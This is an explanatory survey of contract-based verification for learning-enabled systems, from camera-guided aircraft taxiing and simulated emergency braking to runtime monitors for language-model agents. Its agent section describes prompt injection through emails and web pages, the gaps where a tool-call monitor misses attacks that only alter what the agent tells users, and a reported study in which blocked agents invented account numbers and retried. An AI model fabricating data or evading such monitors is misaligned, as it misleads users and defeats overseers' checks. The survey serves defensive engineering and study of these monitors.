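Only the last answer is correct, but all three make the controller turn the aircraft left, as it should. If the aircraft is 6 metres to the right and the network estimates 1 metre, the 5-metre error does no harm as long as the network correctly identifies that the aircraft is heading right.

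A much smaller error can violate the same specification. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres to the right and heading 12 degrees right, and the network estimates 2.6 metres and 11 degrees. Each estimate falls just inside the neighbouring range, so the controller steers straight, and the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway. The coarse ranges exaggerate this danger, but the example shows why a network's average error is a poor guide to the safety of the system that uses it.

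Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that if the camera and network satisfy all the local specifications, they also satisfy the assumption. The local specifications are stricter than the assumption, but engineers can test them on individual labelled images instead of whole sequences. Boeing was using them to help write requirements for the network. The researchers also suggested training a network to meet the local specifications, which are looser than requiring the exact position, but left that for later work.

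### The assumption as a runtime monitor

The simple rule also requires proof that M2 satisfies the assumption, and nobody has such a proof. Tools that prove properties of neural networks work only on networks of modest size. Even with a perfect tool, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image the camera might take from a given position, in any light and weather. In *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides about the project, Pasareanu describes this step as difficult and perhaps impossible.

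The researchers therefore turned the assumption into a runtime monitor, a program that tracks the estimates as they arrive and aborts the run at the first one that violates the assumption, before the controller acts on it. If M1 is accurate, the aircraft stays within its limits until then, however badly the network performs.

To find out how often the monitor would abort, the researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and recorded how often it gave each estimate for each true position and heading. They used these frequencies in a model for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and confirmed that the modelled aircraft never violated either safety property. With both versions of the network they tried, the chance of an abort tended to 1 as the run got longer, but more slowly with the more accurate version.

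Păsăreanu and colleagues list frequencies for the coarsest setting that show how an abort happens. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, about 29% of estimates make the controller turn right, mostly because the network classifies a straight heading as a left one. From the resulting position, about 26% of estimates violate the assumption. Through this route alone, the monitor has a nearly 8% chance of aborting within two steps.

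Aborts would probably be rarer in practice, because in the coarse model a single wrong turn moves the aircraft a third of the way across the taxiway. But even a small chance of an abort at each step adds up over a long run. Boeing's system steers only from one waypoint to the next, so each run is short, though a full journey consists of many runs.

### What a safe abort would require

The PRISM model ends at an abort, so it can't include any later failure. A real aircraft is still rolling along the taxiway when the monitor flags the camera as unreliable. The safety claim therefore doesn't cover what happens after an abort, when the aircraft most needs a safe response.

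In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues suggest that the system could slow down, alert an operator or hand control to the pilot. Each option would need its own contract. Brakes must stop the aircraft before it reaches the edge, but the model does not include speed, so it can't show that there is enough room. A backup steering system must not rely on the same camera images. A pilot must be paying attention and have time to react. A stationary aircraft may also block the taxiway for others, which neither of Boeing's properties covers.

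Frequent aborts would also make the system useless. Pasareanu acknowledges that the monitor keeps the aircraft safe but prevents it from operating. A less restrictive option is a shield, which blocks unsafe commands and lets the controller choose another. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this idea to a simulated taxiing task with 15 combinations of position and heading. Its method replaces the network's single answer with a set of possible answers, calibrated to include the true one with a chosen probability. This may let the aircraft keep moving when the network is unsure, but the calibration is valid only for images like those used to set it.

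### Putting a number on the risk

The second 2023 paper also analyzes how likely the aircraft is to break one of its limits within a certain number of steps if no monitor checks the sequence of estimates. It again replaces the camera and network with a table of frequencies. Of the 7,035 images in which the aircraft was heading straight, TaxiNet classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right. In the model, an aircraft heading straight therefore gets the correct estimate with probability 0.675. The table's size depends only on the number of possible estimates, so the method works for a network of any size.

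The researchers then added a guard that checks the network's internal values for patterns that tended to accompany estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image produces such a pattern, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row. About 82% of the images passed. In the model, the guard made the aircraft less likely to break either limit, and aborts were very rare.

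That last result depends on treating each new picture as an independent attempt. But glare or darkness that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next, so aborts would be more common than the model predicts.

Because the frequencies come from a limited number of images, Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals, but their tool could handle only four steps within two hours. They describe the whole approach as an average-case analysis. It assumes that the images in service follow the same distribution as the test images, and that this distribution does not change.

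### When the light changes

That assumption fails at night. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. For bright images of an aircraft near the centre line and heading straight, TaxiNet's output was correct 964 times and wrongly gave a left heading 44 times. For dark images of the same position and heading, it was correct 499 times and made that error 621 times.

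Watson and colleagues built a separate model for each lighting condition, because a table based on all the images together describes neither. They divided a journey into scenarios, each lasting 20 steps in one kind of light. For every starting position and heading, they computed the probability of an error during the scenario and the probabilities of where the aircraft would be at the end. To join two scenarios, they add the risk in the first to the risk in the second, with the second risk weighted by the probabilities of where the aircraft would be when the first ends.

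The results below give the highest probability that the aircraft breaks either limit, assuming at least a 90% chance that it starts in the centre, heading straight.

| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled, for both scenarios | 30.7% |

The pooled model overstates the risk in bright light tenfold and understates the risk in the dark by almost half. Dividing the journey also saved time. Analysing both kinds of scenario took about 80 seconds, and joining them in any order then took almost no time. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios as a whole.

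Nobody can list the lighting for every future journey, so Watson and colleagues also prove a rule for scenarios in an unknown order. Let φ be a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be, and ε a limit on the risk. The rule reads:

- For each kind of scenario, if φ holds at the start, the probability of an error is at most ε.
- For each kind of scenario, if φ holds at the start and no error occurs, φ holds again at the end.
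- Therefore, if φ holds at the start, the probability of an error during *k* scenarios in any order is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^*k*.

This is an induction like the one in the circular rule, with scenarios in place of clock ticks. In bright light, Watson and colleagues could prove it with ε at 1%, which limits the risk over ten scenarios to 9.6%. For an arbitrary mixture of bright and dark, they needed an ε of 30.6%, and the limit reaches 67% after three scenarios. They warn against relying on the exact figures because their model of the aircraft is so coarse. The difference between the two limits is still a good reason not to use this version of TaxiNet in the dark.

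The rule covers only the conditions that somebody has listed and photographed. Rain, snow and fog would each need their own images, and the method does not yet handle light that fades gradually. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to relax this restriction by using models with ranges of probabilities instead of single values. Their guarantee adapts to the conditions the system meets in use. They evaluated it on a synthetic example and a simulated car on a hill, both much simpler than guiding a taxiing aircraft by camera.

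The runtime monitor's safety claim assumes nothing about the images, so it still holds after nightfall, although the monitor will abort more often. A claim based on frequencies can become false when the light changes, without any signal.

### Proofs that join network solvers and theorem provers

For some networks, engineers can prove that the learned component meets its contract. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes a specification of the network once, and Vehicle passes it to a theorem prover and to Marabou, a solver that can check a network for every input in a given range. The engineer uses the theorem prover to show that any network meeting the specification keeps the system safe. If Marabou shows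 that the network meets the specification, the system is safe by the simple rule.

The first example is a car in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading *x* and the previous reading *y*, and outputs a change in velocity *v*. Its specification is that whenever *x* and *y* are both between −3.25 and 3.25, *v* + 2*x* − *y* is between −1.25 and 1.25. Given that the network meets this specification, one can prove by induction that the car stays on the road for any number of steps. Automatic tools that analyse a network and its surroundings together usually cover only a limited number of steps.

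The second example is a simulated medical device that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network takes five numbers, including the patient's age, weight and current drug concentration, and has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues proved in about 1,200 lines that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit. The proof relies on a standard simplified model that treats the body as a single volume of blood.

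The theorem prover accepts the network's property as an axiom or an assumption without checking the solver's result, so a bug in Marabou or Vehicle could make the final theorem false. Daggitt and colleagues expect solvers to eventually produce proofs that a theorem prover can check.

Both networks are small controllers whose inputs are a few measurements with a clear physical meaning. TaxiNet receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 numbers. The size of this input is one difficulty, and another is that TaxiNet is part of the sensor. In the crosswind example, the network acts on sensor readings whose error is assumed to stay within 0.25. For TaxiNet, engineers would have to prove a comparable limit, and they have no formula for which images show an aircraft 5 metres to the right of the line.

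One workaround is to train a second network to generate the images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a taxiing problem that joins an image generator and a controller into a single network. This network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's state and two that vary the image, so the competing solvers can analyse it. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also replaces the camera with a learned model, and compares the model's images with real ones kept out of its training. This comparison is essential because a proof about such a system covers only the images the generator can produce.

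## Emergency braking with part of the case proved and part tested

In the taxiing case, engineers could prove facts about the controller but could only measure how often the network was right. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines proofs, tests and outside assumptions into a single claim that a whole system meets its contract with at least a certain probability. The paper's main example is a simulated emergency-braking system, which keeps a car from getting too close to the one in front. A November 2026 revision also covers a drone.

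### The parts and their contracts

Three sensors measure the distance to the car ahead. The radar sometimes reads too high when that car is narrow, and the laser sometimes reads too low in rain or snow. The camera's reading always has a small random error. A median filter outputs the middle of the three readings, so one badly wrong sensor can't determine the result. If the readings are 20.0, 20.1 and 60, the filter outputs 20.1.

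A controller then decides how hard to accelerate or brake. A safety filter replaces the controller's command with full braking if the distance reading is too short. The filter's contract makes no assumptions about the controller, so the controller needs no contract. The controller could therefore be a neural network without changing the argument.

| Part | Contract | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | The reading is within 0.1 of the true distance if the car ahead is at least 1.8 wide | Assumed |
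| Laser | The reading is within 0.1 of the true distance in good weather | Assumed |
| Median filter | The output is the middle reading | Proved in Lean |
| All sensors and the median filter, in good weather behind a wide car | The output is within 0.1 of the true distance | Proved in Lean from the three contracts above |
| The same parts, in all other conditions | The output is within 0.1 of the true distance | Tested in simulation |
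| Speedometer | The reading is exact | Assumed |
| Safety filter | It orders full braking whenever the distance reading is at most the buffer distance plus 0.1 | Proved in Lean |
| Brakes | Full braking reduces the speed by 0.9 at each time step until the car stops | Assumed to hold with probability 99% |

Vin and colleagues give no units for this example, but the car widths suggest distances are in metres. The contract for the whole car guarantees that the car always stays more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. It assumes that the car starts from a standstill with enough room, and that neither car exceeds a speed of 5.4 or changes speed too abruptly.

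The separate contracts together imply this guarantee. When the gap shrinks to the buffer distance, the car has to start braking. The reading is at most 0.1 too high, so the safety filter orders full braking, and the brakes stop the car within six time steps, even from the highest permitted speed. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that the gap stays above 5 metres throughout. The proof involves products of unknown quantities, and no algorithm can settle every question in that kind of arithmetic, so they had to write the proof themselves. A program called Pacti worked out many of the simpler combinations of contracts automatically.

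Even for a part as simple as the median filter, someone has to check what the proof proves. One way to find the middle of three numbers is to take the larger number in each pair, then choose the smallest of those results. In the published log, the formula compares the first and second readings twice and never compares the first with the third. For the readings 20.0, 60 and 20.1, a filter that followed this formula would output 60 instead of 20.1. This may only be a misprint, but if the filter had the same error, Lean would still accept a proof that it matches the formula.

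### Probability and confidence

The contracts in the chip cases apply to every run, while a probabilistic contract applies to a run drawn at random from some distribution. Here, a program written in Scenic, a language for describing random scenes, defines that distribution by generating highway traffic with varying weather and vehicles. A contract holds with probability *p* if a random run satisfies "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" with probability *p*. A run that breaks the assumption therefore counts as a success.

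Testers can't observe *p* directly, so they simulate a number of runs, count the successes and calculate a lower bound on *p*. If they draw unusually easy scenes, the bound will be too high. Confidence is the probability that the procedure produces a bound no higher than the true *p*. "At least 99%, with 99.9% confidence" therefore means that the system may fail in up to 1% of runs, and that there is up to a 0.1% chance that the tests were misleading and the system fails more often than that.

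The calculation is simplest when every test succeeds. If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *p*^*n*. For 1,752 runs, this chance is one in a thousand when *p* is 99.61%, and lower for any smaller *p*. So if all 1,752 runs succeed, testers can state a lower bound on *p* of 99.61% with 99.9% confidence. When some runs fail, ScenicProver uses a standard generalisation of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson interval.

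A proof that Lean accepts gives a probability of 1, with no sampling error. For an assumption, the user supplies both the probability and the confidence level. Vin and colleagues assume that the brakes work with 99% probability, at 99.9% confidence, reasoning that separate testing could establish this.

### Adding up the chances of failure

After eight hours of testing, the best bound for the distance readings was 95.59%, so they may fail in up to 4.41% of runs, and the brakes may fail in up to 1%. In the worst case these failures never occur in the same run, so 5.41% of runs contain one or the other. The whole car therefore meets its contract with probability at least 94.59%.

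The union bound implies that if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*1 and *p*2, both hold with probability at least *p*1 + *p*2 − 1. This is true however the failures are related, so engineers don't have to show that they are independent.

The confidence also falls, from 99.9% in each bound to about 99.8% (0.999 × 0.999) in both together. Multiplying requires the two pieces of evidence to be independent, which Vin and colleagues assume. Adding the two 0.1% chances of error would give almost the same result without that assumption.

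These losses add up quickly. If each of ten parts works with probability at least 99%, at 99.9% confidence, then the whole system works with probability at least 90%, at about 99% confidence. With a hundred such parts the bound falls to zero, which guarantees nothing. Engineers can add any number of fully proved parts without weakening the bound.

The two probabilities also have to refer to the same distribution of runs. If a manufacturer measured the brakes on dry roads and the simulated scenes include snow, the 1% can't simply be added to the 4.41%.

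### Merging contracts for different conditions

The table has two contracts for the distance readings because the sensors' assumed guarantees cover only some conditions. In good weather behind a wide car, both the radar and the laser are within 0.1 of the true distance. Two of the three readings are then accurate, so the middle reading is too, regardless of the camera's reading. This argument does not apply in snow or behind a motorcycle.

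Vin and colleagues combine the two contracts with a new operation called a weak merge. Under the merged contract, at least one of the original guarantees holds whenever either of the original assumptions holds. If one contract guaranteed accuracy to 0.1 metres and the other to 1 metre, the merged contract would guarantee only 1 metre. Here the two guarantees are identical, so the merged guarantee is no weaker.

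A scene meets the first contract's conditions with probability *q*. If the first contract holds in at least a fraction *p*1 of those scenes, and the second in at least a fraction *p*2 of the others, the merged contract holds with probability at least *q* × *p*1 + (1 − *q*) × *p*2.

When the first contract is proved, *p*1 is 1. ScenicProver can then check the weather and the width of the car ahead before a simulation starts. If both are favourable, it counts the scene as a success without running it, so all the simulation time goes to difficult conditions. Vin and colleagues report that this applied to 35% of cases. Of the 5,519 runs in the eight-hour analysis, 1,876 succeeded by proof and 3,446 by simulation.

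### What the split gained

Vin and colleagues compared this analysis with one that did not divide the conditions, and calculated a lower bound for the whole car after various amounts of testing:

| Testing time | Conditions not divided | Conditions divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 27.87% | 49.12% |
| 15 minutes | 82.62% | 93.27% |
| 1 hour | 90.49% | 93.10% |
| 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% |

Fifteen minutes of analysis with the conditions divided gave a better bound than eight hours with them undivided. Vin and colleagues say the weaker bound comes from testing the system as a monolith, but their logs show that the tests covered only the distance readings. The rest of the undivided analysis used the same proofs and the same assumptions about the brakes as the divided one. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of dividing the conditions, but it does not show whether dividing the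 car into parts was better than testing the whole car.

The logs also show that the readings failed more often when the conditions were not divided (220 of 3,594 usable runs, or 6.1%) than when they were (197 of 5,519, or 3.6%). The paper does not explain this difference, which is very unlikely to be chance. Both analyses drew scenes from the same program, so the failure rates should have been about equal.

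If the difficult conditions caused failures at the same rate in both analyses, they account for only about 130 of the 220 failures. The other 90 or so would have happened in good weather behind a wide car, where the proof rules out failures. This may be because the simulated radar and laser sometimes break the guarantees that the proof assumes. If so, the 94.59% bound is not valid even for the simulated car.

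The discrepancy also accounts for most of the reported gain. If 3.6% of the 3,594 runs had failed, the undivided analysis would have given a bound of about 94.4% for the whole car, only 0.2 percentage points below the divided one. Checkers like those Intel ran on its assumptions could catch this kind of problem if engineers also simulated some of the scenes the proof covers.

### The drone and its proofs

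The drone example is a better comparison, because the undivided analysis does test the whole system. The simulated drone has to stay at least 1 metre from a wall and from the floor. It estimates its position from satellite signals and, separately, from a camera combined with motion sensors. A safety component limits how fast the drone may approach. The limit in metres per second is the estimated clearance in metres minus 3.2, up to a fixed maximum, so a drone with an estimated clearance of 4.2 metres can approach at no more than 1 metre per second.

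Vin and colleagues assume that both position estimates are accurate to 0.3 metres when satellite reception is good and the wind is within a stated limit. They also make assumptions about how the drone responds to commands. Proofs in Lean cover the calculation of the clearance and the speed limit, and show that the drone is safe in those conditions.

Neither analysis found a failure in eight hours. Testing the whole drone produced 1,752 successful runs and a bound of 99.61%. The divided analysis simulated 1,738 runs and counted another 1,980 by proof, which raised the bound to 99.81%. Both bounds hold with 99.9% confidence. Because nothing failed, they depend only on the number of scenes, so running ordinary tests on a second computer would have raised the bound nearly as much, without any proofs or assumptions about the sensors.

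Proofs now take much less work to produce. Writing the braking system's proofs by hand was slow, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote the drone's proofs in minutes. A proof that takes minutes to write and replaces hours of simulation is worth having even for a modest gain, although somebody still has to justify the sensor guarantees it relies on.

### What the simulated car leaves out

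In a real car, the camera's distance estimate would probably come from a neural network. In this example, the estimate is the true distance plus a small random error, so the case tests a way of combining evidence. Unlike Daggitt and colleagues, Vin and colleagues do not verify any neural network. A real network's mistakes depend on the image, as Watson and colleagues found with TaxiNet in the dark. ScenicProver can work with more realistic sensors from compatible simulators, so engineers could use it to test a real vision network. The bound would still apply only to the simulated system, as Vin and colleagues acknowledge.

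The bound also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. In the difficult conditions alone, the bound on the distance readings was 93.34%. If a car met only those conditions, in the same proportions, the overall bound would fall from 94.59% to 92.34%.

Even so, the example shows a practical advantage of composition. ScenicProver prints its argument as a tree that ends in proofs, tests and assumptions, so a reader can see where each part of the 5.41% comes from. An engineer with evidence that the brakes work with probability 99.99% could change one number and raise the total to 95.58% without running a new simulation. Readers can also use the tree to find errors, like the discrepancy in the failure counts, that they couldn't detect from the final percentage alone.

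The example is far from what a road vehicle needs. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, a November 2026 announcement by the US road-safety regulator, the American standard requires emergency braking to activate at speeds up to 90 miles per hour and to avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a range of tests. Vin and colleagues' contract does not mention pedestrians, and its limit is about 12 miles per hour if its speeds are in metres per second.

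It also places no limit on needless braking, and a car that never moved would satisfy it. NHTSA is asking for data on false alarms because unexpected braking can be dangerous too. The agency has proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from 2029 to 2031, partly because 2025 models still had trouble avoiding collisions at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests.

A bound of 94.59% allows a failure in about one run in 18. Not every failure is a crash, because a single reading that is 0.11 metres off counts as a failure even if the car stops in time. Even so, the bound is far too weak to show that a car is safe. To show with 99.9% confidence that failures occur in fewer than one run in a million, testers would need about 6.9 million runs without a failure. At the speed of the undivided braking test, that would take 21 months. More computers would shorten the time but would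 not help this system, because its distance readings fail in several per cent of runs, and the assumption about the brakes alone allows one failure in a hundred.

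## Contracts for language-model agents that work together

The braking contracts concern measured distances and speeds, but much of what a language-model agent produces is ordinary text. The part that most resembles a chip's signals is the tool call, a structured request to other software, such as "issue a refund of $50 to this account". Each call has a name and a list of arguments that a program can read exactly. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks contracts over these calls without a language model as the judge.

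### One agent and its tool calls

Each time an agent calls a tool, ContrAgent runs a fixed set of simple tests. These check which tool the agent is calling, whether an argument matches a pattern, how many calls it has made and what permissions the user has. Temporal logic combines the tests into requirements on the whole session, and ContrAgent tracks each requirement as the calls arrive.

In the researchers' refund example, the guarantee requires that an approval occur, that no refund come before it, and that no refund exceed $42. If the agent obtains approval but proposes a $50 refund, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves and sends the agent a short explanation. A fuller contract could also assume that the company's policy service supplies valid authorisation data.

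A contract has one of three verdicts at any moment:

- **FAIL:** the agent has broken the guarantee beyond repair, and the assumption can still hold.
- **IDLE:** the surroundings have broken the assumption beyond repair, so the guarantee no longer applies.
- **ACTIVE:** neither has happened, although the agent may still have something left to do.

If the contract requires a confirmation after every refund, its verdict stays ACTIVE while a confirmation is outstanding. This requirement is a liveness property, which no finite run of a chip can refute. An agent's session ends, however, so the verdict becomes FAIL if the confirmation has not come by then.

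ContrAgent can also score recorded sessions. If the assumption failed at any point in a session, the final verdict is IDLE, even if the agent broke its guarantee first. This loophole comes from defining a contract as "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", a form Abadi and Lamport gave up for that reason. It is less of a problem for the live monitor, which blocks the agent's violation when it happens.

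Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. The agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, attempted 280 tasks.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | None |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
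| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With a weaker model, written instructions blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. SOPBench suits ContrAgent because it supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints that converts directly into contracts. The same contracts caught only about 75% of 5,435 recorded unsafe sessions from other runs of the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all the misses to violations that no contract covered. Xiao and Liu also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is based on.

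Another experiment tested ContrAgent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. ContrAgent blocked actions whose target, such as a recipient's address, came from such text and was not legitimate for the task. On recorded runs from 22 models, this reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. The researchers took the legitimate targets from the benchmark's task descriptions, whereas a real company would have to supply its own list. The recordings also cannot show what an agent would have done after a block.

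How an agent responds to a block can matter more than the block itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they responded to a block by inventing account numbers and trying again. The survey rates the evidence for the 5% figure as very weak because it comes from a single study. ContrAgent's agents did far better on SOPBench, but the tasks and models were different, so the comparison can't show whether ContrAgent's explanations helped.

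### What tool calls leave out

Suppose an agent reads a report and emails a summary to a client. A contract can require the agent to open the report first, restrict who receives the email and limit the email's length. The contract can't express a requirement that the summary accurately reflect the report, because that depends on what both texts mean.

The failures in the experiments fit this limit. Of the injection attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, and some only changed what the agent told the user. In a test on 571 recorded sessions, ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe ones, and 97% of its alarms were correct. The unsafe sessions it missed were harmful because of what the text meant.

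Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, proposes using a language model to grade whatever ordinary code can't test. A run must pass both the coded tests and the grader. This lets a contract cover more, but the grader is a learned component whose error rate somebody has to measure. Song reports no controlled experiment.

Even a rule that code can check may be a poor measure of safety. On another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the domain. When an attempt counted only if the model also obeyed every rule, the share fell to zero. Most of the violations were of a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share rose to between 19% and 59%.

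Somebody also has to translate a company's policy into logic. In ContrAgent, a language model drafts the formulas and people review them. The review is important because translation can change a policy's meaning. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

### Passing work between agents

ContrAgent can check whether several contracts conflict, but this check doesn't show that one agent's guarantee satisfies another's assumption. Xiao and colleagues leave composition across agents to future work.

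*Towards Engineering Multi-Agent LLMs* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) applies a simple form of assume-guarantee contract to teams of agents that write software. Each contract lists the documents an agent needs and those it must produce. For example, a coder needs a plan and produces code, and a reviewer needs code and produces a review. On one set of programming tasks, failures fell from 112 to 34, a reduction of 69.6%. In the least favourable test, the reduction was 8.3%.

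A language model classified those failures. The researchers introduced contracts, structured messages and checks between stages at the same time, so the effect of the contracts alone is unknown. The contracts are also weak, since any file of code satisfies the reviewer's assumption, even if the code doesn't work.

### Three layers that feed one another

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes stronger contracts for a single agent. Its example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed.

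| Layer | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | The plan follows the user's intent and the rules | It rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
| Operational | The surroundings are ones in which the robot is certified to act | It blocks Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way |
| Functional | Each movement is physically safe | It stops the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

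The user layer guarantees an authorised plan, which the operational layer assumes. The operational layer guarantees suitable surroundings and a speed limit, which the functional layer assumes. Write U, O and F for the events that the three guarantees hold. The chain rule of probability then gives:

P(safe) = P(U) × P(O given U) × P(F given U and O)

If each factor is 99%, the whole system is safe with probability 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97.03%. The formula doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because each factor is a layer's success rate among only the runs in which the earlier layers succeeded. Measuring those factors is harder than measuring each layer's overall success rate. If testers know only that each layer succeeds in 99% of all runs, the union bound used for the braking system shows that the whole system is safe in at least 97% of runs. The true figure could be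 as high as 99% if all three layers fail in the same runs.

Bensalem and colleagues also offer a supposedly tighter lower bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, but it is actually an upper bound. Suppose all three layers always fail together, in 1% of runs. The system is safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 97% + 3 × 1% = 100%. The error is dangerous for layers that share a language model, which are the most likely to fail together. In the paper's robot example, this "lower bound" is 83.0%, but the exact value from the same figures is 82.6%.

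Their case for three layers is that information becomes available at different times. A program can check a plan before the robot moves, but it can't determine whether Room 15 is in use until sensors report it, and it can't check a movement that hasn't begun. This is a good argument for checking at different times.

It is a weaker argument for three separate layers. Under their theorem, a design with fewer layers either fails one of their requirements or "implicitly reconstructs" the three stages inside a single component. A single program that checked the plan, then the room and then each movement would count as three layers, so it could never be a counterexample. They reply that auditors need explicit boundaries to measure each stage. Such boundaries help to locate faults, but testers can also estimate the safety of the whole system by running it and counting the safe runs. Three layers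 also suit robots better than software agents. A refund agent has no movements to control, and ContrAgent uses one monitor to check both proposed calls and their results.

The proposal includes no experiments and covers only one agent. For several agents, Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces every instruction back to an authorised person.

### How often copies of a model fail together

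Developers often use one agent to check another, and both may run on the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measures how often such agents fail together. An earlier version of the framework multiplied the agents' success rates, which is valid only if the agents succeed or fail independently once the handoff between them is sound.

In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another in 18,000 short missions. The tasks included adding up orders, applying refund policies and checking transactions against limits. Ordinary code scored each agent against its contract. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, and the second ran on each of three models for 6,000 missions.

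| Second agent's model | First agent fails | Second agent fails | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Smaller model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Model from another vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

When the two agents were copies of one model, at least one failed in 2,418 missions, and both failed in 2,177 of those. Both agents therefore failed in 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if they had the same individual failure rates but failed independently.

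The overlap in the fourth column is misleading when one agent is much weaker. The smaller model from the same vendor failed alone in 757 missions, which lowered the overlap even though its failures were closely tied to the first agent's. The odds ratio corrects for this. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first fails by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds, so independent agents would have a ratio of 1.

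By that measure, using a different model significantly weakened the link between failures. Changing the vendor as well made no significant difference in the main experiment. In two smaller experiments that arranged the agents differently, using a different model again weakened the link, but changing the vendor had mixed results. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to emphasise the odds ratio after seeing the data. The measure they had registered in advance also showed less dependence with a different model, but did not support the expected ranking of vendors.

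Part of the 90.0% overlap may come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent can make the second one fail. But the handoff can't explain all of it, because pairs of agents that ran on the same model without seeing each other's work still had an overlap of 83% to 85%.

Difficult tasks are another likely cause of joint failures. If some tasks are too hard for almost any model of this size, even unrelated models will fail on them together. The 79.4% overlap between models from different vendors suggests that this effect was large. The experiment therefore shows that changing the model helps, but not that most joint failures come from using the same model.

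Bhardwaj and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by McDonnell and colleagues, in which three older kinds of machine-learning classifier made joint errors 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Those classifiers used different learning methods, so components can share failures without sharing a model. Huang and colleagues observed shared blind spots among agents from the same model family, but did not measure them in the same way.

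These figures may not apply to today's best models, which are far more capable than Mistral Small. In a further test, the first agent ran on Grok 4.5 and failed in 1.7% of missions. The second agent, still on Mistral Small, failed in 5.9%, and the overlap was 29%. The failures were still far from independent, but engineers can't assume that the 90.0% figure holds for every pair of agents.

### Backups and pipelines

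Suppose each of two agents fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail in 1% of cases. Now suppose their failures overlap by 90%, meaning that both agents fail in 90% of the cases where at least one does. Let *x* be the chance that both fail. The chance that at least one fails is 0.1 + 0.1 − *x*, so *x* / (0.2 − *x*) = 0.9, which gives *x* ≈ 0.095, or about 9.5% of cases.

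Correlated failures matter when the agents are redundant, meaning that one success is enough. If a reviewer checks for a writer's mistakes, a mistake gets through only when both fail. An engineer who assumes the two fail independently would expect the reviewer to reduce the failure rate from 10% to 1%, but it falls only to 9.5%.

Voting among copies of one model has a similar weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues consider a majority vote among three agents that each fail 39% of the time. If the agents failed independently, the majority would be wrong about 34% of the time. The researchers estimate that this would rise to about 37% if the failures were as dependent as those in the experiment, which is hardly better than running one agent.

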